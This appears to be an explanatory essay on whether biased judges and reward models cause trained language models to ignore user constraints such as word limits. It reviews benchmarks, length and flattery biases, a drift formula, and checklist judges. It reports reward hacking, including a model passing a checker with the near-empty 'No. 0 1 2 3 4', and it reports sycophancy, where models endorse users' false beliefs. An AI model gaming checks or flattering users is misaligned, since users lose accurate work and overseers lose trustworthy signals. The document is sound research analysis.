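# Establishing that judge bias causes constraint violations in trained language models

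## Judges, policies and the causal question

Developers train a language model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, and whatever supplies the scores is the *judge*. A judge can be a reward model, which developers train on comparisons between answers to produce a numerical score. It can also be a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt, or an ordinary program. If a judge gives higher scores to answers that ignore a user's word limit, the policy may learn to ignore word limits. It is hard to show that this has happened and that the judge caused it.

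Suppose a user asks, "Give me three tips for sleeping better, in under 50 words." One answer gives three tips in 38 words. Another gives five, explains each, and takes 120 words. The longer answer contains more advice and a judge may well score it higher, although only the shorter one does what the user asked.

"Three tips" and "under 50 words" are *constraints*, requirements that anyone can check by counting. An answer that fails one is a *constraint violation*. *Overshoot* means giving more than the user asked for, whether in words, items or sections. *Constraint neglect* means answering as if the user had never stated the constraint. The 120-word answer is an overshoot. It is also neglect if the policy writes the same five tips when the request contains no limit, because the limit then had no effect.

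A judge can have two faults that are easy to confuse. An *adherence-blind* judge gives an answer nearly the same score whether or not it breaks a stated constraint. *Judge bias* is a systematic preference for a feature that does not make the answer better for the instruction given, such as length when the user wanted brevity. Adherence-blindness alone does not reward the policy for writing more. If the judge also prefers length, training rewards longer answers, which break upper length limits more often than short ones. The *reward gap* measures the combined effect as the mean score of violating answers minus the mean score of complying answers to the same prompts.

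### Where the habit can enter

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage could introduce a tendency to break constraints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a convenient example, a model family with publicly released data and checkpoints for every stage.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, in the case of Olmo 3. Presumably little of that text pairs a request that sets a limit with an answer that keeps to it, so a model that has only been pretrained may keep writing past the limit. The line between pretraining and post-training is blurry, since the Olmo team deliberately mixed in instruction data before post-training began.

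The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The Olmo 3 Instruct models were trained on about 2.15 million prompts at this stage, about 137,000 of them for precise instruction following. If the example answers exceed the limits in their prompts, the model learns to exceed limits too, and if few prompts contain limits, it learns little about following them. The result of SFT is usually the *starting policy*, the model just before training against the judge.

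Developers then collect preference data, which consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, notes that public preference data seldom contain length instructions. In its own sample of 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, the preferred answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and the rest were nearly equal in length. Such pairs can teach a model that longer answers are better, but they can hardly teach it that a word limit overrides this.

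From the pairs, developers fit the judge. The usual reward model, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set it out, gives each answer a score r and predicts that answer A beats answer B with probability

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Fitting a reward model minimises log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over the pairs. This loss has no term for constraints, and any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers can lower it, including length, which is easy to detect. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, identified reward models as the main source of length bias in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the practice of training a policy against a reward model learned from preferences. A prompted language model needs no fitting but is also biased; the GPT judge in the Olmo pipeline tended to favour longer answers.

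The last step is to optimize the policy. PPO, GRPO and RLOO are reinforcement learning algorithms that sample answers from the policy and reinforce those the judge scores highly. Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reinforcement learning loop, so whatever labelled the pairs acts as the judge. At this stage, a modest reward gap can grow into a large change in behaviour, and a formula gives the size of that change under idealised conditions.

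### The claim as a counterfactual

Suppose a policy breaks word limits in 12% of its answers before training against a judge and in 30% afterwards. This 18-point change is its *drift*. Saying that judge bias caused the drift means that a judge without the bias would have produced fewer violations, given the same starting policy, prompts and algorithm. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish this, because other parts of the training could also have caused the change. Researchers need a second run in which only the judge changes.

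The claim has three links:

1. The judge scores violating answers higher than complying ones. Researchers can measure this without training anything.
2. Training raises the policy's score on what the judge prefers. A strong KL penalty can prevent this, and so can a starting policy that almost never produces a violation to reinforce.
3. Violations rise because of that pressure. A policy might earn its higher scores by getting more facts right while its answers grew longer for some other reason.

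The clearest example of the design concerns a different behaviour. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". Their judges underrated correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, and policies trained on strict versions of those judges refused most such questions. To find the cause, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections on the 750 training questions, then set by hand the verdicts on the twelve former-state capitals that the model had answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals it had answered correctly before training when all twelve were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. When equally strict graders rejected answers at random, the model lost only 4–5% of these capitals, so strictness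 does not explain the result.

The experiment gave these policies no constraints, such as word limits. One side result comes closer to overshoot. Policies trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs. Yue and Vance argue that the form of an answer, unlike its factual content, does not depend on the question, so what a policy learns about form carries over. Overshoot is mostly a matter of form, so the same transfer is plausible there, but the experiment did not test it.

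### Four rival explanations

A model may pick up the habit of violating constraints in pretraining, before any judge scores its answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports a test that added maximum word counts to 802 general requests. The base models Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B exceeded the limit in 63% and 72% of their answers, compared with 7% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. The base Llama-3-8B averaged 1,935 words, so much of this is probably a failure to stop at all. Measuring the starting policy on the same prompts shows whether the habit was inherited or appeared only during training against the judge.

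Supervised data can also change constraint adherence a lot. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the older OLMo 2 on different data mixes and tested the resulting models on IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check. Adding mathematics data to the base mix gave a score of 54.0, while adding instruction-following data gave 74.1. No judge scored the policy's answers at that stage. Either a violation count at the end of supervised fine-tuning or a comparison that varies the supervised data while keeping the same judge would help separate the effect of the data from that of the judge.

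The training algorithm might itself lengthen answers, for instance by weighting long answers differently from short ones. Training with the same judge under several algorithms would reveal this, as would training under one algorithm with a reward that does not depend on length.

Finally, any further tuning can erode skills the model already had. If that is what happened, other skills should decline along with constraint adherence, and an equally long run against an unbiased judge should do the same damage. Two Olmo experiments illustrate the first check. Continued supervised training on a larger model's answers lowered the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5 and IFEval from 79.7 to 76.0, which looks like general loss. Using DPO instead to favour those same answers over a much weaker model's raised the average to 72.9 but lowered IFEval to 75.2.

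Neither a general loss of skill nor a judge misreading the answers can explain that second result. No judge read the answers, because a rule always chose the larger model's answer. The larger model also scores 25 points higher on IFEval than the weaker one. Ettinger and colleagues found that pairs built by this rule favour long answers, which may partly explain the result. Someone who saw only the IFEval scores before and after preference training could easily have mistakenly blamed a judge.

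### Counting violations with a program

If a researcher uses a language model to find the violations, that model may have the same bias the study is trying to measure. It would then score the 120-word answer highly, as the judge did in training, and the results would not show the drift. Counting the words with a program avoids this problem.

IFEval is the standard tool for this. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote 541 prompts using 25 types of instruction, such as word limits, an exact number of bullet points and a ban on commas. A short program checks each instruction. Strict accuracy at the prompt level is the share of prompts whose answers satisfy every instruction as written. Loose accuracy also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes asterisks, the first line or the last line, in any combination. It therefore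 accepts an answer that puts a required closing phrase in bold. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it can also accept an answer that exceeds a word limit, since deleting a line shortens the text. Strict accuracy is therefore the safer measure of overshoot.

Even the strict total can hide overshoot, because IFEval's length instructions include minimums as well as maximums. A policy that grows wordier will tend to satisfy more of the minimums and break more of the maximums, so the overall score might hardly change. Detecting overshoot therefore requires a separate count for upper limits.

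The checking programs also have weaknesses. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) notes that some of IFEval's checks have built-in assumptions, and that a mismatch between a prompt and its check can produce false positives or negatives. A more serious problem is that a useless answer can pass. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to a request with a substantive explanation. When the same request also required it to include exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check.

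Training on the program's verdict alone pushes policies in this direction. Across five model configurations, Yoon and colleagues saw constraint satisfaction rise from 27.0 to 44.9 on IFBench, a benchmark with a wider range of checkable constraints, while answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a ten-point scale. An experiment that compares judges needs to measure quality as well as count violations, or a judge that rewards near-empty answers will appear to solve the problem. The quality ratings here came from a language model, so they bring back the risk of judge bias that the program was meant to avoid.

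### How well judges detect violations

Judges struggle to assess whether answers satisfy constraints. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions with about seven answers each. Human annotators and checking scripts recorded which constraints each answer satisfied. One answer ranks above another only if it satisfies every constraint the other does and at least one more. Wen and colleagues compared the rankings of 22 judges with this reference using the Kendall correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, reached 0.609, while human annotators reached 0.755.

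Both of those figures come from grading against a checklist that listed each constraint. Without the checklist, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 0.238 to 0.054. Dedicated reward models, which score whole answers, also had no checklist, and none averaged above 0.133. Grading without a checklist is more relevant to ordinary RLHF, where the reward model typically receives only a prompt and an answer.

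The judges were worse at recognising broken constraints than satisfied ones. Wen and colleagues scored detection with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 0.845 on satisfied constraints and 0.335 on broken ones. Broken constraints were rarer, making up about a quarter of the total, and humans also scored lower on them, but by a much smaller margin (0.744 against 0.923).

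Malik and colleagues found a similar weakness with a simpler test. A judge must pick the only one of four answers that satisfies a constraint, as checked by a program, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The leading model overall, a reward model from Skywork, averaged 84.1 across all the benchmark's domains but picked correctly only 66.3% of the time on this test. Some other highly ranked models were correct only 35 to 45% of the time.

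These results show that judges miss constraint violations, but the causal claim needs more than that. Wen and colleagues removed pairs in which the violating answer was better written or better styled, and Malik and colleagues checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the answer. In the sleep-tips case, by contrast, the violating answer looks better. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built 319 pairs of roughly that kind, and several judges of the time, including ChatGPT, did worse than chance. This was partly due to selection, because for most of the set the researchers discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges usually got right. Newer judges do far better on the same pairs, and Wen and colleagues describe the test as close to saturated.

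One comparison also hints that a judge that misses more violations trains a policy that commits more of them. *VerIF* (2025) describes training for instruction following with a language model as part of the judge. Replacing that model, QwQ-32B, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lowered the trained policy's IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.9. In tests by Wen and colleagues, QwQ-32B was also better at recognising broken constraints, with an F1 of 0.455 against 0.251. But the two models differ in many other ways, and nobody varied only their detection of violations, the way Yue and Vance did with their twelve verdicts.

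## Predicting drift from what the judge prefers

Researchers can measure a judge's preferences before training by editing answers or prompts and seeing how the score changes. Predicting what a trained policy will do from those preferences is harder. Under idealised conditions, a short formula gives the trained policy's behaviour from both the judge's preferences and the starting policy.

### Scoring matched pairs

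Longer answers tend to contain more information, so when they get higher scores, the judge may be rewarding either the length or the information. Tests for length bias can separate the two by using matched pairs, in which both answers respond to the same prompt and differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers for five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Both answers in a pair are rewrites, so side effects of rewriting, such as smoother grammar, should largely cancel. The researchers used 100 questions per feature, four reward models and three prompted language models, and had three people judge each pair.

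The judges preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The preference for structure is probably the least alarming, despite the high percentage, because the human annotators liked lists too. Reward models disagreed with the annotators on only about 15% of the structure pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Liking lists would become a bias if it persisted after the user had written "no lists", but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this.

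They looked for the origin of these preferences in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices. The reward models seem to have amplified modest regularities in their data.

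Length bias can favour short answers as well as long ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models a choice between a wrong and a correct answer to school maths problems. The correct answer was either concise, averaging 171 words, or padded, averaging 477. An unbiased judge would choose it equally often in either version. An older reward model based on DeBERTa chose it more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, chose it less often when it was padded. A judge that prefers concise answers would make a policy trained on its scores more likely to violate minimum lengths, and might even help it keep to maximum ones.

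Other biases were more uniform. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise judge correctly, the model sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models, shows why matching is useful. Its scores rise with length over the varied answers in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.27, yet Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalise padding. Relying on the correlation alone would give the wrong direction for the bias, at least for maths answers.

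Results also depend on the unit of measurement and on the prompts. The percentage of pairs won does not show how much a feature changes the score, and training responds to the size of that change. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, therefore average the difference in score, using three language models as rewriters so that the result does not depend on one model's habits. By this measure, the same Skywork model favoured lists on 64 requests for how-to guides but not on a broad mix of 512 prompts. Likewise, a preference for length measured on open-ended questions may be absent, or stronger, on prompts that state a word limit.

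### Deleting the instruction

Researchers can also keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. If a judge takes an instruction into account, removing the instruction should change the scores.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this with reward models that score solutions to maths problems, deleting the whole problem and leaving only the solution. Without a reward model, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 64.4% on four maths benchmarks. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem, the average rose to 66.5%. When the reward model picked without seeing the problem, the average was still 66.1%.

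These reward models do use the problem when it is there, since their scores moved much more when Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in it than when they deleted it. Deleting the problem may remove little information, because a worked solution tends to repeat the quantities it starts from.

A word limit is a cleaner case, because an answer rarely repeats it. A researcher could score the 38-word and 120-word answers to the request for three sleep tips in under 50 words, then delete "in under 50 words" from the prompt and score them again. Suppose the long answer leads by 1.2 points without the limit. If it still leads by 1.1 points with the limit, the judge is close to adherence-blind and also prefers the longer answer. If it trails by 2 points with the limit, the judge generally prefers the longer answer but gives the limit more weight. Training on prompts with limits uses the scores given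 with the limit in place, so a judge of the second kind would do no harm there. Xu and colleagues studied only mathematics, and their result does not show which kind is common.

### From reward gap to drift

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a formula for how far training shifts a behaviour. The paper studies sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed, and does not apply the formula to constraint violations. Extending it to them is a small step, since the theorem holds for any bounded measure of an answer.

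The derivation starts from the usual training objective. For a given prompt, the policy π should maximise

average of r under π − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀).

Here r is the judge's score, π₀ is the starting policy, and KL measures how far π has moved from it. A larger β means a weaker penalty and so stronger pressure towards high scores. (Many papers use β for the penalty coefficient itself, which is 1/β here.)

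Define a new policy by multiplying the starting probability of each answer y by e^(βr(y)) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) under the starting policy. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

(1/β) × (log Z − KL(π, π*)).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so π = π* maximizes the objective. Ideal training only reweights answers that the starting policy could already give.

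Now let g(y) be 1 if answer y violates the constraint and 0 if it complies, and write E₀ for an average under the starting policy. The violation rate is E₀[g] before training and E₀[g × e^(βr)] / Z afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives

drift = (E₀[g × e^(βr)] − E₀[g] × E₀[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov₀(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

The middle expression contains the definition of a covariance, which gives the theorem its form. Violations become more common exactly when violating answers have larger weights e^(βr) on average than complying ones.

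For a yes/no behaviour the result simplifies. Let p be the starting violation rate, m₁ the average weight of violating answers and m₀ the average weight of complying ones. Then

drift = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so

drift ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap.

The exact result is easiest to use when stated as odds, the chance of a violation divided by the chance of compliance. Ideal training multiplies these odds by m₁/m₀.

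### A worked example

Suppose β = 1, complying answers all get the same score, and violating answers all score exactly 1 point higher. The odds of a violation then rise by a factor of e, or about 2.72. If the starting policy violates the constraint 30% of the time, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16 and the violation rate rises to about 54%. If it violates the constraint 1% of the time, the rate rises to only about 2.7%. The approximation for small β gives 51% and 2.0%, both somewhat low.

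A judge need not be extreme to produce a gap of 1 point, since in the standard model for fitting reward models, an answer that leads by 1 point should win 73% of comparisons. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward model fits the annotators' preferences perfectly, the reward gap equals the average log-odds with which annotators prefer the unwanted kind of answer. They also show that a high win rate does not guarantee a positive gap. Annotators could prefer agreeable answers in nearly every pair, yet a few agreeable answers that lose very badly could pull the average score below that of the corrections. The percentages in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore do not by themselves show even the direction of drift.

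The pressure in this example is also mild. The table gives the ideal violation rate after training for the same 1-point gap and larger values of β.

| Violation rate before training | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 90% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Malik and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.05 in their PPO training, which corresponds to β = 20. Real runs stop well short of the ideal policy, so the odds are unlikely to grow by a factor of e^20. But a low starting rate offers only limited protection if training continues long enough.

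Strong pressure also makes the average reward gap a less reliable guide, because e^(βr) gives enormous weight to the few highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of drift reverses. This can happen if every violating answer scores 1, while 99% of complying answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. The average gap then clearly favours violations. From a starting rate of 30%, violations rise to 49% at β = 1 but fall to 9.5% at β = 3, where the rare excellent complying answers dominate. A policy that occasionally writes a superb 45-word answer might therefore drift first towards overshoot and later away from it.

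### Why the judge and the starting policy cannot be separated

The formula multiplies the reward gap by p(1 − p). The gap depends mostly on the judge, while p depends only on the starting policy and so reflects pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. If either factor is zero, there is no drift, so the judge and pretraining can both be responsible for a policy's violations.

In the example, a judge with no reward gap would have left the rate at 30%, so the judge's gap caused the rise from 30% to 54%. The 54% level, however, depends on both the judge and the starting policy. Replacing the judge with an unbiased one would lower it by 24 points, to 30%. Keeping the judge but starting from the policy with a 1% rate would lower it by 51 points, to 2.7%. These two effects add up to more than 54 points, so it makes no sense to treat them as shares of the blame.

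A biased judge will cause little drift, and so appear harmless, if the starting policy almost never or almost always breaks the constraint. Under weak pressure, the formula gives the largest drift in percentage points when the starting rate is 50%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B exceeded word limits in about 7% of its answers. The judge in the worked example would raise that to 17%, a smaller increase in percentage points than the same judge causes from a starting rate of 30%.

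An average violation rate over many prompts can also mislead, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. One policy might break the limit 30% of the time on every prompt, while another always breaks it on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest. Both average 30%, but only the first will drift as calculated. The second will not drift, because it never gives the judge both kinds of answer to the same prompt, so p(1 − p) = 0 on every prompt. Predicting drift therefore requires several answers per prompt.

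This is also where the theory is furthest from practice. It treats the answers to each prompt as a distribution that training can adjust without affecting other prompts. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so behavior reinforced on one can spread to others. Drift could then occur even on prompts where the starting policy always complied. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they assume unlimited data for the reward model and an exact optimum, and that real training may depart from their predictions because it has neither.

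### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions, mainly from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. To introduce a user's belief, they had the user either add a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" or challenge the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt they generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. Agreement had a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so correction scored higher on most. The share where agreement scored higher was similar for all three reward models and rose slightly when the user challenged the first answer.

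The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and used best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The answers came from a different policy, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3, which was not told to agree or disagree. As predicted, when N increased, the share of sycophantic picks rose for prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell for those where it favoured correction. The researchers do not report how often the gap correctly predicted the outcome for individual prompts.

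This is a real test, but an easy one to pass, because the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers. The result mainly shows that a gap measured on answers written to specification carries over to answers that a policy gives naturally. Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for best-of-N that does not assume ideal training.

The paper's only evidence about actual training is one comparison, in which a public PPO-trained version of the same Llama 3 policy was more sycophantic than the version before PPO. This agrees with the idea that optimization can increase sycophancy. But the comparison covers the full set of prompts, and on most of those the measured gap favoured correction. Sycophancy could still rise overall if the gaps favouring it were larger or fell on prompts where the starting policy's answers varied, but the paper does not check this.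 It also does not say whether any of the three reward models was used to train that checkpoint.

Another uncertainty is that answers written under an instruction to support the user may be warmer and more assertive as well as more agreeable, and a reward model might score them higher for their tone. Shapira and colleagues point this out, and add that they did not control for length.

A test on constraints could avoid instructed answers. Researchers could sample answers from the starting policy on prompts with word limits, use a program to sort them into violating and complying, and average the judge's scores in each group. The difference between the two averages is the gap that the formula requires. It would predict drift but not explain it. If the answers that exceed the limit also contain more useful facts, the judge may be rewarding the facts, and violations would increase anyway. Matched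 pairs that differ only in padding would show whether the judge rewards length itself. A convincing study would need both the gap to predict drift and the matched pairs to attribute it to a bias.

### Comparing many judges

Another approach is to measure the quality of many judges and test whether the better ones produce better policies. Malik and colleagues did this with 113 reward models. For each prompt in seven benchmarks, they sampled 16 answers from the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT and used each reward model to pick the best one. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicted the average quality of the answers it picked, with a correlation of 0.87.

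The relationship was weaker for IFEval, the benchmark of checkable constraints and the most relevant one here. Malik and colleagues note that IFEval results also correlated less with the other six tasks, so following constraints may be a more distinct skill. Either way, a judge's general quality is a poorer guide to whether it will select answers that satisfy constraints.

Wen and colleagues came closer to the question by measuring constraint adherence both in the judge benchmark and in the answers the judges picked. They collected 300 new instructions from an online chat platform, with eight answers each, and annotators checked every answer against every constraint. Fifteen judges then each picked one answer per instruction as the best. Judges that did well on IF-RewardBench tended to pick answers that satisfied more constraints, and the correlation was clearly stronger than for earlier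 benchmarks. This is useful for choosing a judge but not very surprising, because ranking answers by adherence and picking the most adherent one are nearly the same task.

In training, however, a reward model's benchmark score mattered mainly when it was very low. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Nine of the reward models came from the same model family as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6. The worst of the 17 reward models, which scored 6.1, lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

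Five other reward models had good benchmark scores but matched the policy less closely. Three were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but different post-training. The other two were trained from Tulu, but on different preference data. One of the Llama models had the highest benchmark score of all 17 reward models, 72.9, but the policy trained with it reached only 54.5, barely above its starting score.

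The match between judge and policy can therefore confound any comparison across judges. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models do. Fein and colleagues found that, in all five of their models, scores correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's style, usually at about 0.1 but at 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. If a policy trained with one judge violates more constraints than a policy trained with another, the reason could be that the first judge misses violations, that it comes from a different model family than the policy, or that its training data contained few answers like the policy's.

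Comparing the 17 reward models provides less evidence than comparing 17 independent judges would, because many are variants of one recipe with a different learning rate or number of passes over the data. Even with 15 unrelated judges, chance would produce an ordinary correlation stronger than 0.5 about once in twenty tries. Judges that are good at spotting violations are also usually better at other things, and a correlation cannot separate these abilities. The PPO results are averages over nine tasks, taken from the best checkpoint of each run. This is a sensible way to find a good model, but it could hide a rise in constraint violations, especially late in training.

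### What selection leaves out

Much of this evidence comes from best-of-N selection because it takes little compute. Selection isolates the judge well, since every judge can choose from the same answers, but it has some serious limits as evidence about trained policies.

The best-of-N theorem implies that choosing the best of N answers multiplies the probability of any given answer by at most N, so a violation that occurs 1% of the time can reach at most 16% under best-of-16, however strongly the judge favours it. Repeated training updates have no such limit. During training, the policy also begins to write answers that the starting policy would almost never have produced, and the judge may score these quite differently from the answers that researchers measured beforehand.

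Selection also changes no parameters, so it cannot show a habit spreading from one prompt to another. And it depends on how varied the answers are, as drift does in the formula. Malik and colleagues tried generating the 16 answers with stronger policies, but too many of the answers were already correct, so the choice of judge made less difference. They went back to the weaker policy.

Their own results show that a reward model can do well at best-of-16 selection and poorly in PPO training. The reward model that scored 72.9 on the benchmark also made the best selections of all 17 reward models, averaging 56.4 on the best-of-16 tasks, but PPO training with it produced one of the three weakest policies.

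## Changing the judge while keeping the prompts: checklist feedback against reward models

Best-of-N selection does not change the policy. To measure how a judge affects a policy, researchers have to train the same starting policy several times on the same prompts, with a different judge each time. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They wanted to show that a new kind of judge trains better policies, not to find what causes constraint violations. But they tested every trained policy on IFEval, where a program counts the violations, so their results are also relevant to that question.

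### Two answers per prompt, five judges

The starting policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and language models. For each prompt, the policy wrote two answers and a judge scored both. The higher-scoring answer became the chosen one and the other the rejected one. To avoid training on near-ties, the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most in score, then trained the policy on them with DPO for two epochs.

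They compared five judges:

- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model that ranked fourth on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, in July 2025.
- ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a smaller reward model that ranked 24th on the same list.
- A four-rating judge. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger relative of the policy, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the average was the score. The recipe comes from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.
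- A plain judge, in which the same 72B model gave each answer one overall score from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 attempts.
- A checklist judge, in which the same 72B model scored each answer separately on every item of a checklist written for that prompt, again with 25 attempts per item.

The 72B model also wrote the checklists. For each prompt, it received answers of varying quality from four Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and listed the ways an answer could fail. Each checklist item is a yes/no question, such as whether the text contains three commas, and has an importance weight from 0 to 100. Where a short program could check an item exactly, the researchers averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the model's score. An answer's total score is the weighted average of its item scores.

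DPO uses only the label on each pair, so the size of a judge's preference affects training only through the choice of pairs. That choice could still have a large effect. If a reward model's score depends on length, the pairs with the largest score differences will tend to be those whose answers differ most in length, and the policy will train mostly on them if pairs are selected by score difference.

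### Constraint adherence after training

The table gives results for the starting policy and for each policy trained from it. Two rows are extra comparisons, one using a simpler kind of checklist and the other using supervised training with no judge. All figures are percentages, and the IFEval columns give the share of prompts whose answers satisfy every instruction.

| Source of the training signal | IFEval strict | IFEval loose | FollowBench | InFoBench |
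|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 | 83.5 |
| Four-rating judge | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| Plain 72B judge | 68.9 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 76.1 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| 72B judge with simpler checklist | 69.5 | 74.3 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Imitation of a larger model | 64.1 | 66.9 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

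Training with any of the four judges that had no checklist lowered strict accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 points, while training with the checklist judge left it almost unchanged. The IFEval improvement that Viswanathan and colleagues emphasise is in the loose scores.

Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. FollowBench gives prompts with one to five constraints, and the column shows the average share satisfied. InFoBench splits each prompt into separate requirements and also reports the share satisfied. Skywork training lowered the FollowBench score by 3.2 points and raised the InFoBench score by 3.9, and ArmoRM training also lowered the first and raised the second. One possible reason is that many InFoBench requirements ask for something to be present, so a fuller answer satisfies more of them. Another is that both benchmarks rely largely on a language model to decide what an answer satisfies,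 which makes IFEval the safest of the three for this question.

Skywork's decline on FollowBench is also uneven. The share of answers that satisfied every constraint fell from 87.4% to 79.6% when there was one constraint, but rose slightly, from 54.4% to 56.5%, when there were five. A policy that had learned to ignore constraints in general would probably not show this pattern.

An outside measurement gives evidence on the first link of the causal claim, which concerns the judge's own scores. The same Skywork model was right 40.3% of the time on the constraint test by Malik and colleagues, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time, although it averaged 75.8 over the whole benchmark. So a judge that was poor at spotting violations trained a policy that produced more of them. However, the judge may have been adherence-blind without being biased.

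The reward models also differ from the 72B judge in size and model family. Skywork derives from Gemma and ArmoRM from Llama, while the 72B judge is a Qwen model, like the policy. A mismatch between judge and policy hurt PPO training in experiments by Malik and colleagues, and it could matter here too. General judging ability does not explain the ranking. Skywork scored 98.1 on RewardBench's reasoning questions and the checklist judge scored 88.5, yet the policy trained with the checklist judge committed fewer violations.

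### The same judge with and without a checklist

The most informative comparison is between the plain judge and the checklist judge, because the same 72B model scored responses in both. The policy trained with the checklist scored 3.7 points higher on strict IFEval, 2.9 points higher on FollowBench and 8.0 points higher on InFoBench. The judge model's size, ancestry and general ability cannot explain these differences, but several other things changed along with the checklist.

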